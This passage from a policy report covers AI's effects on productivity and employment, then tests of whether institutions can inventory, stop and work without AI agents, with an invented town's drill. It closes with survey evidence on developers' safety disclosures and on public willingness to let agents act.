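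The forecasts are consistent, because 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. Nearly half of the expected gain in output per person therefore comes from employing fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Employees in the United States, who answered the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

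An executive can't see a half-per-cent change in sales per employee among price rises, new contracts and staff turnover, so small gains would probably be reported as "no effect". The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey also covered all kinds of AI, most often text generation, and ended just as the use of agents began to grow quickly, so it provides little evidence about agents.

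The 69% depends on how the survey defined and sampled users. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports an OECD estimate that 20% of all firms, and 52% of those with 250 or more employees, use AI. A ministry that multiplied its assumptions by 69% instead of 20% would more than triple its estimate of the savings. Neither figure is u, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department tries a chatbot once a week.

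Executives have so far been poor at forecasting how AI will affect their staff numbers. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of McKinsey's yearly survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. A year later, 14% said it had. The two rounds may not have surveyed the same people, but the gap is wide enough to make planners cautious about the 0.7% figure.

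### Headcount, entry-level staff and job security

In 2026, the OECD asked employers and workers about the same changes. According to OECD documentation, its AI Surveys of Employers and Workers covered over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers in 13 countries. The employers came from 11 of these, as Belgium and Poland took part only in the worker survey. The summary of the OECD's brief on the results puts the number of countries at 14. An earlier round in 2022 covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries, so simple comparisons between the two rounds are unreliable.

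Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the preliminary results, reports that 39% of employers that used AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had cut it. Among employers that didn't use AI, 12% had made cuts. These figures are hard to reconcile with mass redundancies, but they don't show that AI protects jobs, since growing companies may be more likely to buy it.

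A small group of employers linked their cuts to AI. Of these, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only laid people off and 31% had done both. In the same group, 47% said the cuts had hit entry-level staff harder than experienced staff.

Workers worry more about AI job losses than their employers' plans would justify. According to Kommersant, 8% of workers knew of AI-related cuts where they worked, while 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. This fear was more common among young people and those without secondary education. Of employers using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on headcount over the next year.

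The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* also finds no widespread displacement, and few firms that say AI played a major role in their job cuts. It finds a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

One weakness of these answers is that employers may blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the reason. Payroll records don't have this problem, but they don't show why jobs were cut.

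### National figures on productivity and white-collar jobs

At first glance, the latest American productivity figures look like the boom that AI companies have promised. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics release dated 8 December, shows that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Output rose while hours stayed flat.

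An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a year, so it exaggerates both good and bad quarters. Over the past twelve months, output per hour grew by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Much of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT, let alone agents.

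The productivity figures are also uncertain by about as much as the effect a planner is looking for. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put twelve-month growth at 2.1%, so the revision added 0.3 points. The gain executives expect from AI is just under 0.5 points a year.

Some economists explain the productivity growth without mentioning AI. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits business investment in equipment and research. He also points out that people who changed jobs after the pandemic have stayed in their new jobs and become better at them. Some of the equipment may well be for AI, but the BLS measures productivity by dividing output by hours worked and doesn't record which tools people used. Its headline measure also leaves out government, so it would not include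 gains from a permit office working faster.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from hires that companies never made, so it barely shows in unemployment.

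AI may be one cause, but the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have reorganised around it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on extending an old trend through a pandemic and the hiring surge that followed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) deals with some of these problems by comparing workers inside the same firms, using monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms. A downturn that hit whole companies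 would not easily produce that pattern, though one that hit junior office work in particular might.

European evidence points partly the same way. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, because fewer people were leaving jobs as well. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) is more sceptical, because young people's position relative to other workers began to worsen before large language models spread, and employers usually cut entry-level hiring first in a slowdown.

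Both claims can be true. AI may have added to a decline that started for other reasons, in which case its effect is greater than zero but smaller than the whole decline.

### Two Danish studies with different answers

Denmark has the best data for studying individual firms, and its two main studies seem at first to contradict each other. In one, Humlum and Vestergaard (summarised by Imas) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not changed their hiring either.

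*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly records of every wage payment to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. Adopters tend to be larger and to employ more people in occupations exposed to AI, so the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier employment trend. Relative to those trends, employment at adopters had fallen 6% behind employment at non-adopters after two years and 11% behind by late 2025.

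The shortfall occurred only among adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Hiring was 25% below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the studies, since Humlum and Vestergaard's results end around the point where the gap found by Bonin and colleagues was still small. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied chatbot use in particular occupations, while Bonin and colleagues studied whole firms and any kind of AI. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 may have differed from others in ways that did not show up in their earlier employment. For example, a founder may have already decided to keep the company small.

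Even the larger effect hardly changes national employment yet, because the firms that shrank employ too few people. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms' adoption of AI. The finding about small firms is also in tension with the OECD's finding that people at large employers face more risk, so a policy aimed only at small employers or only at large ones would be premature.

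### Whether the gains are late or overstated

Economists disagree about why large savings on tasks have had such small effects on firms. Imas thinks most of the gap is due to delay, because firms have to train people, redesign procedures and remove the bottlenecks around the tasks that AI has made faster, as they did with computers. As late as 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve work, has argued for some time that the gains from AI would come later.

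Research from Germany offers some support for this view. *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz* (Mauer, 2026), a study from the employment research institute IAB, found that much AI use at work is informal and that employers haven't built it into their processes. A companion IAB release, *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026), reports that people rate AI as more productive where employers have integrated it. The higher ratings could mean that reorganisation is the missing step, or that well-run firms do everything better, including introducing AI.

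Some people who hold this view think the wait is already ending. After a large upward revision to American productivity, Imas wrote in March 2026 that he saw signs of a gain from AI in the figures. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, had come to agree with Brynjolfsson about this. Annual productivity growth was then 2.8%. The latest twelve-month figure is 2.4%, although people used agents far more in 2026 than in 2025. One year's growth is too noisy to refute their view, but it hasn't accelerated as a simple version of the argument would predict.

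The other reading is that much of the reported time saving did not happen. Few researchers hold this view in full. The International Labour Organization's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) comes close to a moderate version, concluding that gains are real but "often unverified and uneven". Workers report saving only a few per cent of their working hours, about the same as in the worked example above.

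The best evidence for overstatement is that people tend to think they are more productive than measurements show. METR's first trial showed this for individual programmers. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues shows it for companies, where executives perceived much larger gains than revenue implied. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to revenue taking time to follow, but it would also appear if the executives were too optimistic.

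A European Central Bank survey has similar limits. In June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work, and 47% said its quality was better (Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*). Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the results.

The Danish findings only partly fit either reading. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers told Humlum and Vestergaard that they saved more than an hour a day, yet average hours and pay didn't change. It looks as if workers overstated their savings. But the hours of workers on fixed schedules wouldn't change even if they saved an hour and used it for something else, and 17% of workers in firms with active programmes said they had taken on new tasks. The reduced hiring in the later study suggests that some of the savings are real, because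 a firm that hired fewer people without gaining anything from AI would soon be short of staff, unless its sales had also fallen.

Danish records already show which firms adopted AI, when, and whom they employed, but output still needs to be measured. Adding each firm's hours and value added (its sales minus what it buys from others) would show whether the firms that hired fewer people produced as much as before. If the savings are mainly delayed, value added per hour should dip after adoption and then rise, most of all in firms that reorganised. If they are mainly overstated, it should stay flat however long researchers wait. The surveys would also have to ask about agents separately, and about spending on reorganisation.

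Randomisation would make the comparison stronger. A large employer could introduce agents in its branches in random order and compare their sales, costs and staffing for two years. Researchers have already measured business results in smaller experiments. Imas describes one with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 had no significant average effect on revenue or profit over five months. Stronger businesses seemed to gain and weaker ones to lose. The model is now old and the businesses were tiny, but revenue and profit are the right outcomes to measure.

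Anyone who argues that productivity gains are delayed should also say how long the delay will last. Otherwise, they can attribute every disappointing year to reorganisation. The executives' three-year forecasts provide a usable deadline of around the end of 2028. If productivity at firms that reorganised early has not risen by then, the better explanation will be that the savings were overstated.

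### What to assume in a budget

A finance ministry could reasonably add between zero and half a percentage point to its forecast of annual productivity growth over the next three years to account for AI of all kinds. The upper end is roughly what executives expect on average, though American executives' answers would justify about three-quarters of a point. The ministry should first check whether its forecast already includes some of this, since recent growth may contain gains from AI. Modelling a much faster case also makes sense, because agents are improving quickly and none of the surveys captures what the newest ones can do. But the ministry shouldn't commit to spending the extra revenue projected in that case.

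Higher productivity may also bring in less tax than expected. American output per hour rose by 2.4% over the past year, while hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7%. The share of output that goes to workers is the lowest since records began in 1947. Whether or not AI is the cause, a government that relies on income tax and payroll contributions would collect less from such growth than one that taxes profits effectively.

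The evidence on jobs supports planning for fewer entry-level openings rather than for mass layoffs. Unemployment claims would show this decline late, because people who have never had a job often can't claim. Monthly figures on hiring of people under 25, by occupation, would show it sooner. Governments with payroll records like Denmark's can already produce these figures.

A board has better information than a ministry, because it can measure a, u and c in its own departments. It should count a saving only when a budget falls or when the freed time produces something that customers pay for. Cutting junior posts because of a forecast is risky, since in five years the firm will need experienced people to check agents' work, and those people will come from today's juniors. An organisation with a €10 million payroll and the shares in the worked example might budget for a net cost in the first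 year, €100,000 of savings in the second and €300,000 once the new procedures work. If the second year's accounts don't show the €100,000, it should lower the third year's figure.

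## Measuring whether institutions are ready

*Readiness* means the skills, data, rules, staff and fallback arrangements an institution needs to use agents or deal with them safely. An office can know how much time an agent would save and still be unprepared to use one. For most institutions, readiness requires six things: an inventory of the agents in use, staff who can judge the agents' work, usable data, a named owner for each agent, a way to stop an agent, and a way to carry on without it.

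Surveys usually measure readiness by asking managers whether they have these things. A manager can honestly say yes and be wrong, so asking someone to do the job and timing them is a better test.

### Six practical tests

| Component | Test | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every agent that can make payments, then compare the list with the bank's access records | The bank knows of an agent that isn't on the list |
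| Staff | Slip ten letters with known mistakes into a week's checking, and remove them before they go out | Staff approve several of them |
| Data | Compare 50 random entries in the by-law database with the official texts | Repealed rules, or nobody knows which version is current |
| Owner | Phone each agent's owner without warning and ask what the agent may do | The owner has left, or can't stop the agent |
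| Stop | Revoke an agent's access and time how long it takes until its next action fails | It takes hours, or queued actions still go out |
| Fallback | Switch the agent off for a day and process the normal queue by hand | Only one person remembers how |

The pass marks should depend on the work the agent does. An agent that can pay out thousands of euros an hour must be much quicker to stop than one that sorts the post.

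The inventory comes first because the other tests only cover agents that somebody knows about. Asking departments what they use will miss agents they have forgotten or don't want to disclose. Access records are more reliable, since an agent can't make payments without an account, a key or a card. New Zealand has surveyed AI use across its government agencies, and Digital.govt.nz describes plans to look for uses that other agencies could adopt. A list of uses helps with that, but an office dealing with a faulty agent needs to know what the agent has permission to do.

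Under the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026), a British public body can call its data ready for AI only if the data are well managed and thoroughly understood, with the right people and processes behind them. The service has been working with The National Archives to determine whether legal data can meet that standard. The permit office has the same problem on a smaller scale with its repealed by-law.

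An office can stop an agent by pressing a button in the supplier's software or by cancelling the agent's access to the bank, the register and the email system. It should test both methods, since the button may be unavailable if the supplier's software has failed. The fallback also has to work when the office didn't choose the shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown that disrupts their daily operations.

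### What companies report

Large organisations seem to have given agents more power than they can supervise. The consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior executives and officials in 25 countries. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery arrangements that covered most or all of their agents. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the chief executives said they could shut an agent down immediately.

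The survey also found that some 99% of organisations using agents had reported an incident or near miss in the past year. This figure is less useful because nearly every organisation gave the same answer, so it can't be used to tell which ones are ready. An organisation that watches its agents closely will also notice more near misses than one that doesn't.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The survey covered several kinds of AI, from chatbots to process automation. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing, lost control of it or lost track of agents' permissions. Of all respondents, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision, and 45% believed their people used its output without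 checking it. Most respondents (87%) said AI projects needed quicker authorisation, and nine in ten of that group also thought the approval and monitoring arrangements should work better.

The MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG survey of 2,102 people in 116 countries took place in spring 2025, so it mostly describes the early adoption of agentic AI. BCG had described 35% of companies as exploring agentic AI, but Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, count the same 35% as having adopted it. They argue that organisations are adopting it well before they have a strategy or have settled who may decide what. Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority at their organisation, while 35% expected this within three years. The report calls this 250% growth, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than a rise of 25 percentage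 points. BCG sponsored the research and sells advice on the reorganisation it recommends.

Small firms are less ready. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of 2,018 firms in 12 countries. Although 60% said they had a digitalisation strategy, only 13% regularly reviewed which staff could access their systems. Just 12% gave formal security training, and 46% had minimal security measures or none. Only 3.6% of the firms using AI have agents so far, but a firm that doesn't know which employees can access its systems is unlikely to know which agents can.

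These figures don't represent small firms in general. Online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten distributed the questionnaire to their business customers, who probably use more technology than average. Japan supplied 1,376 of the responses, while Finland and the United States supplied 23 each. Every country has equal weight in the results, so one Finnish firm counts as much as about 60 Japanese ones.

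### Training and unofficial use in government

The widest recent survey of public servants covers AI in general, not agents. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), sponsored by Google, surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries in late 2025. About 74% used AI, though Min (2026) notes that nearly half of the French respondents had never used it at work.

In Britain, which did fairly well on training, 37% had received any. Three-quarters of those people found AI easy to use, but that doesn't show whether they would notice if it cited the wrong by-law. Because a training register only shows who attended, measuring that skill would take something like a test with planted mistakes.

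Staff who don't get official tools often use their own. In workplaces with few approved tools and little support, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins, and 70% had used AI for work without their manager knowing. KPMG (2025) found a similar pattern in Canada, where 22% of public bodies had adopted AI but half of the public servants who used it at work relied on publicly available tools. Thomson Reuters estimates that about 27% of government professionals use unapproved tools, compared with 34% across all professions. The estimates differ partly because employers may have approved some publicly available tools.

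The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) draws on 31 interviews in eight administrations and describes a similar situation, though it does not quantify it. Many civil servants already use AI to draft emails or summarise reports, while most of their employers are still working out how to use it safely and at scale.

Most of this unofficial use is probably chatbots, where the main dangers are leaked data and bad advice. An unofficial agent with access to an employee's email account can also send messages. A ministry that builds its inventory from procurement records would miss that agent.

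### What developers disclose about safety

A buyer can't judge an agent's work in advance without knowing how the developer tested it. The best public record of this testing is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers chose the agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information on each, eight of them about safety and evaluation. They read public documents and wrote to the developers, but did not test the agents.

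The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a product. A system card for the underlying language model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

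| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat applications | 12 | 44% |

Business platforms, which institutions are most likely to buy, disclosed the least, and many leave safeguards to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four others that run autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A town using such a platform might have to switch off its permit agent to stop a faulty parking agent.

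Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. So a town that buys a second agent as a backup may find that both stop working in the same outage.

An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing, and the developer may still have done testing. Only four developers commented substantively on the draft entries, and some developers may have published more during 2026. Customers can often obtain documents that the public can't, so before signing, a buyer should ask for test results on the agent itself, in the version the buyer will receive. If the supplier refuses, the buyer will have to do more testing of its own.

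### Nesta's "social readiness" assessments

An agent can pass every technical test and still be unacceptable to the public. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has developed a way to assess public acceptance of one tool at a time. It uses a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of people before and after they study and discuss a subject.

Nesta begins with a technical assessment, in which an independent expert reviews the tool against a standard list of risks. Small groups then watch short videos about the findings, discuss the tool's benefits, risks and possible safeguards, and answer polls along the way. Nesta publishes the results as a label for public-sector managers, with a longer report and the developer's response.

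The first assessment, in May and June 2025, involved 144 people in 18 groups. They considered Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes for officials to check. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 67% thought it would benefit consultations, but only 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight. After hearing how the developers planned to prevent manipulation of the model, more than three-quarters were still worried about it.

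The second assessment covered Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta reports that 74% of 137 participants thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks.

Neither tool is an agent that files letters or makes payments, and participants liked Consult partly because people still made the decisions. Nesta says Consult will need a new assessment if its developers remove the human check or have it recommend decisions. Agents would often need one for the same reason, so a town can't treat approval of a tool that sorts comments as permission for an agent that acts on them.

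With about 140 people, the margin of error on a single percentage is roughly eight points. The participants had also spent hours on a subject that most of the public will never study, so their views show what people might accept once informed, not how they would react to a letter from an agent without that preparation. Still, the assessments produced specific demands, and the team behind Consult accepted the recommendations.

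### Readiness scores and country rankings

Rankings cover far more than any drill can, mostly by counting what outsiders can easily see. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British firm that advises governments. According to the Tashkent Times, the 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three groups. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups, including policy capacity, infrastructure and resilience.

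Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) described the country's rise of seven places to 49th as a sign of growing confidence in its AI policy. The country could have climbed without changing anything, because the ranking had so many new indicators. Its best score, 84.5, was for policy capacity. That is useful, but a government can have an excellent strategy and still lack an official who could cut off an agent's access to payments.

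Public First's *Methodology* describes an index based on a survey of about 300 people per country, recruited from online panels that pay participants a small fee. The index averages five scores with equal weight: enthusiasm, training, access to tools, clarity of rules, and how far AI is part of everyday work. None of these scores measures whether services improved.

The five scores have equal weight, but those that vary more between countries have more influence on differences in the overall score. In the country results that Public First publishes, civil servants' enthusiasm ranges from 43 to 79, while their access to approved tools ranges only from 41 to 55. The gap between the top and bottom countries on enthusiasm is therefore worth about seven points in the overall score, and the gap on access less than three.

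India is in the top group of Public First's ten countries. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reports that India ranks 27th in the world in the Oxford Insights index. Both results could be right, because staff optimism is different from the strength of national infrastructure, but a minister could cite only the more favourable one.

The OECD scores governments on AI as part of its Digital Government Index, based on their answers about AI strategies, oversight bodies, transparency and use of AI. The index has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 public servants in 26 countries used its free readiness check to assess themselves in 2025, though people who seek out such a check are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

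A readiness score is useful for planning if institutions with high scores later have fewer serious failures, recover faster or provide better services. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for any of these indices. Public First does report that 91% of public servants feel confident using AI where rules and support are clear, compared with 45% where they are not. But its score for clear rules already includes whether people feel confident that their use of AI is allowed, so part of that gap comes from how the score is defined.

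The closest thing to evidence comes from companies that sell help with controls. EY (2026) found that organisations with connected controls over their agents were more likely to report greater savings. If 6% of the whole sample had such controls, that is only about 105 organisations. Well-run companies may also be better at both controls and saving money. IBM, which sells software for such controls, found that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer security incidents than those relying on manual governance, according to CIO Dive. This comparison doesn't show that the controls caused the difference.

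A national audit office could do a better study by giving 100 town halls a questionnaire, running the six tests at each, and recording for a year how long failures lasted and what they cost. If the questionnaire predicted the losses as well as the tests did, the tests would be an unnecessary expense. Until someone does this, a ranking is best used as a list of policies that a country might be missing.

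### A high score and a failed drill

Eastmoor, an invented town, answers yes to 11 of the 12 questions on a readiness questionnaire and scores 92%. A month later, an outside examiner runs a drill on a copy of the town's payment system, so no real money is at risk.

At 10:00 the examiner tells the head of finance that an agent is refunding permit fees twice, but doesn't say which one. By 10:25 the staff have found two agents in the town's register that have payment access, and both are working normally. At 11:40 they find a third through the bank's records. The parking team set it up last year, and the employee responsible for it left in May. The town's stop button works only for agents on its main platform, so staff have to call the supplier, who disables the agent at 13:10.

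| Question | Answer on the questionnaire | Result of the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a register of agents? | Yes | It omits one of three agents that can make payments |
| Does every agent have an owner? | Yes | One owner has left |
| Can you stop an agent? | Yes | It takes 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Can you work without agents? | Yes | One clerk in four knows how to issue refunds by hand |

If the agent had sent one wrong refund of €80 every two minutes, the town would have lost €7,600 by 13:10. The loss would have been €400 if the head of finance had been able to block the agent's payments at the bank by 10:10.

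Eastmoor answered the questionnaire honestly. The register, the owners and the stop button all exist, but Eastmoor wasn't asked whether they cover every agent. It could fix most of this cheaply by comparing its register with the bank's records every month and giving a duty officer the power to block payments. It should then repeat the drill on a day when different people are working, because staff may have learned only how to deal with the parking agent.

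### Whether adoption is too slow or too fast

Public First and its partners think governments' main problem is that they move too slowly. Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, urges policymakers to remove barriers. Only 18% of the public servants in the survey thought their governments used AI very effectively. The best argument for this view is that delay is also risky. Staff denied approved tools use personal accounts that nobody monitors, and an institution that never tries agents won't have anyone who can judge them. Existing services can also be poor. Only 13% of the people who assessed Magic Notes were satisfied with the current social care process. Among businesses, waiting may let large firms pull further ahead, since the gap in AI use between large and small firms in OECD countries grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

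The opposing view is that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. Its best argument is that moving too early can do more harm than waiting. An office that waits six months loses six months of savings, but an agent with too much access can send wrong payments or refusals all weekend, and some recipients will act on them before anyone notices. The controls also become harder to fix later, as the staff who remember the manual process leave. The EY figures support this view, as does the lack of published safety testing. In late 2025, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*.

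Companies with something to sell have paid for evidence on both sides. Google sells AI tools, while EY and IBM sell services to help control them.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all AI alike. The evidence that governments are too slow mostly concerns chatbots and other tools whose output a person reads before using it. Giving staff an approved version of these tools quickly is probably safer than leaving them to find their own. The evidence on weak controls matters more for agents that can act, and the case for waiting is stronger for them. Eastmoor could give every clerk an approved chatbot this month and still keep agents away from its bank account until it can cut off their access within ten minutes.

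## Finding out what the public will let agents do

Even if Eastmoor learns to cut off a faulty agent within ten minutes, its residents may not want an agent handling their refunds at all. A survey is the cheapest way to find out, but surveys about agents have produced very different results. In one American poll published in November 2026, 68% of adults said they used an AI agent at least once a week. In another, 32% said they would consider using one.

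Few people use something every week that they wouldn't consider using, so the two polls must have measured different things. It helps to separate awareness (whether people have heard of agents), willingness (what they say they would let one do) and use (what they have already let one do). A town that is planning a service needs to know about willingness and use, because awareness is a poor guide to either.

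### Three polls and the best-friend claim

The 32% figure comes from Conjointly, a Sydney market research firm that asked the same questions in Australia and the United States. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% of 1,442 Australian adults would consider using a personal agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half of the Australians would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first, compared with 40% of 1,385 Americans.

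If half of Australians would allow none of the tasks, up to half would allow at least one, about twice as many as would consider using an agent. The same people can therefore seem keen or wary depending on which answer is reported.

In a Censuswide poll of 2,000 adults in Britain, 84% would give AI agents at most moderate control over their lives, according to the Ukrainian news report *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (InternetUA, 2026). That figure combines the 34% who would give agents no control with the 50% who would accept low or moderate control, so "half of Britons would give AI agents some control" would have been an equally accurate headline.

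The 68% figure comes from SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half of SEON's 2,026 respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested.

The best-known industry figure shows much more enthusiasm. *Talk to my AI agent* (Oteh, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy Accenture, found that 74% of consumers would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them.

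| Sample | Who ran or paid for it | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,442 Australians | Conjointly, market research | Considering a personal agent | 26% would |
| 2,000 Britons | Censuswide; InternetUA names no sponsor | Control over one's life | 84% moderate at most |
| 2,026 Americans | SEON, fraud prevention | Using an agent for a personal task | 68% weekly |
| 2,026 Americans | SEON, fraud prevention | An agent using one's credit card | 50% uncomfortable |
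| 25,590 people in 16 countries | Accenture, consulting | An agent or a best friend making a purchase | 74% trust the agent more |

The Accenture claim changed as it spread, and the changes matter because taking advice from an agent is very different from letting it spend your money. The headline of *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) left out the purchase and reported only that 74% trusted an agent more than their best friend. *Gen Z trust AI more than friends for buying advice* (Mitchell, 2026) applied the figure to deciding what to buy, and *Accenture study* (The Diplomat Bucharest, 2026) applied it to trusting an agent over a friend's recommendation.

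Even in its original form, the claim only compares an agent with a friend. Someone who would let neither buy a washing machine can still prefer the agent, and most people have probably never asked their best friend to do their shopping. In the same survey, 32% would let an agent choose a purchase within set limits, with a check before payment, but only 9% would let it buy on its own. That 9% is close to the 7% in Conjointly's Australian results who would let an agent make a purchase unchecked. Much of the disagreement disappears when the questions are similar.

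### How wording, sample and sponsor change the result

SEON's figure of 68% probably depends on what people think an agent is. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of US adults had ever used a chatbot. Unless the use of agents rose sharply over the summer, many of SEON's respondents must have counted ChatGPT or a voice assistant such as Siri as an agent. OpenAI's logs support this, since hardly anyone with a personal account had used Codex by June.

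Mentioning a benefit in a survey question also changes the answer. B&T's *Atomic 212 reveals Australians are ready for AI powered brand experiences* reports that 63% of 1,005 Australians would accept an AI-only service if it cost less than what they pay now. Because the question offers a discount, it partly measures people's interest in paying less. The result also isn't directly comparable with Conjointly's 26%, since an AI-only service needn't involve an agent.

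Survey samples can exclude the people most likely to reject AI agents. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025) surveyed only adults aged 18 to 65 who shopped online every month and had a payment card. Respondents also watched a video of AI-assisted shopping. This is a sensible way to study likely customers, but it can't show what the public thinks.

Averages across countries depend on which countries they include. Accenture's 16 countries range from India, China and Brazil to Sweden and Japan. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that people in China are among the most optimistic about AI in general, while those in Japan are among the least. A global figure of 74% could therefore be a poor guide to opinion in any one town.

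Sponsors can get a result that suits them without inventing anything, because they choose the questions and which answer to report first. Accenture, which advises brands on preparing for agents, led with 74% when it could have led with 9%. SEON, which sells fraud protection, asked a lot about fraud. But a sponsor's interest doesn't show whether a figure is too high or too low. A more careful survey by a consumer organisation found more discomfort with agents buying things than SEON's did.

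### What the more reliable samples show

Most of these polls use online panels that people choose to join. Pollsters can adjust the sample to match the population's mix of ages and regions, but panel members may still be more comfortable with technology than the general public. In a probability sample, researchers instead draw households at random, so each has a known chance of selection. The sampling method matters more for polls about agents than for most subjects, because people's comfort with being online is so closely related to their views on agents.

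The best survey of this kind that asks about agents is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025, some of them by phone. NORC first explained what an agent was and gave two examples, then asked how comfortable people would be with an agent doing five things "without needing your approval each time".

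| Action by the agent | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Switch to cheaper insurance or credit | 56% |
| Move money between the person's accounts to avoid fees | 57% |
| Buy and sell investments | 62% |
| Buy routine products that are running low | 64% |
| Apply for a loan or credit card | 74% |

These results have weaknesses too. People answered many questions about bias, errors and data before the ones about agents, which may have made them warier. The interviews are more than a year old, and Consumer Reports campaigns for consumer protection.

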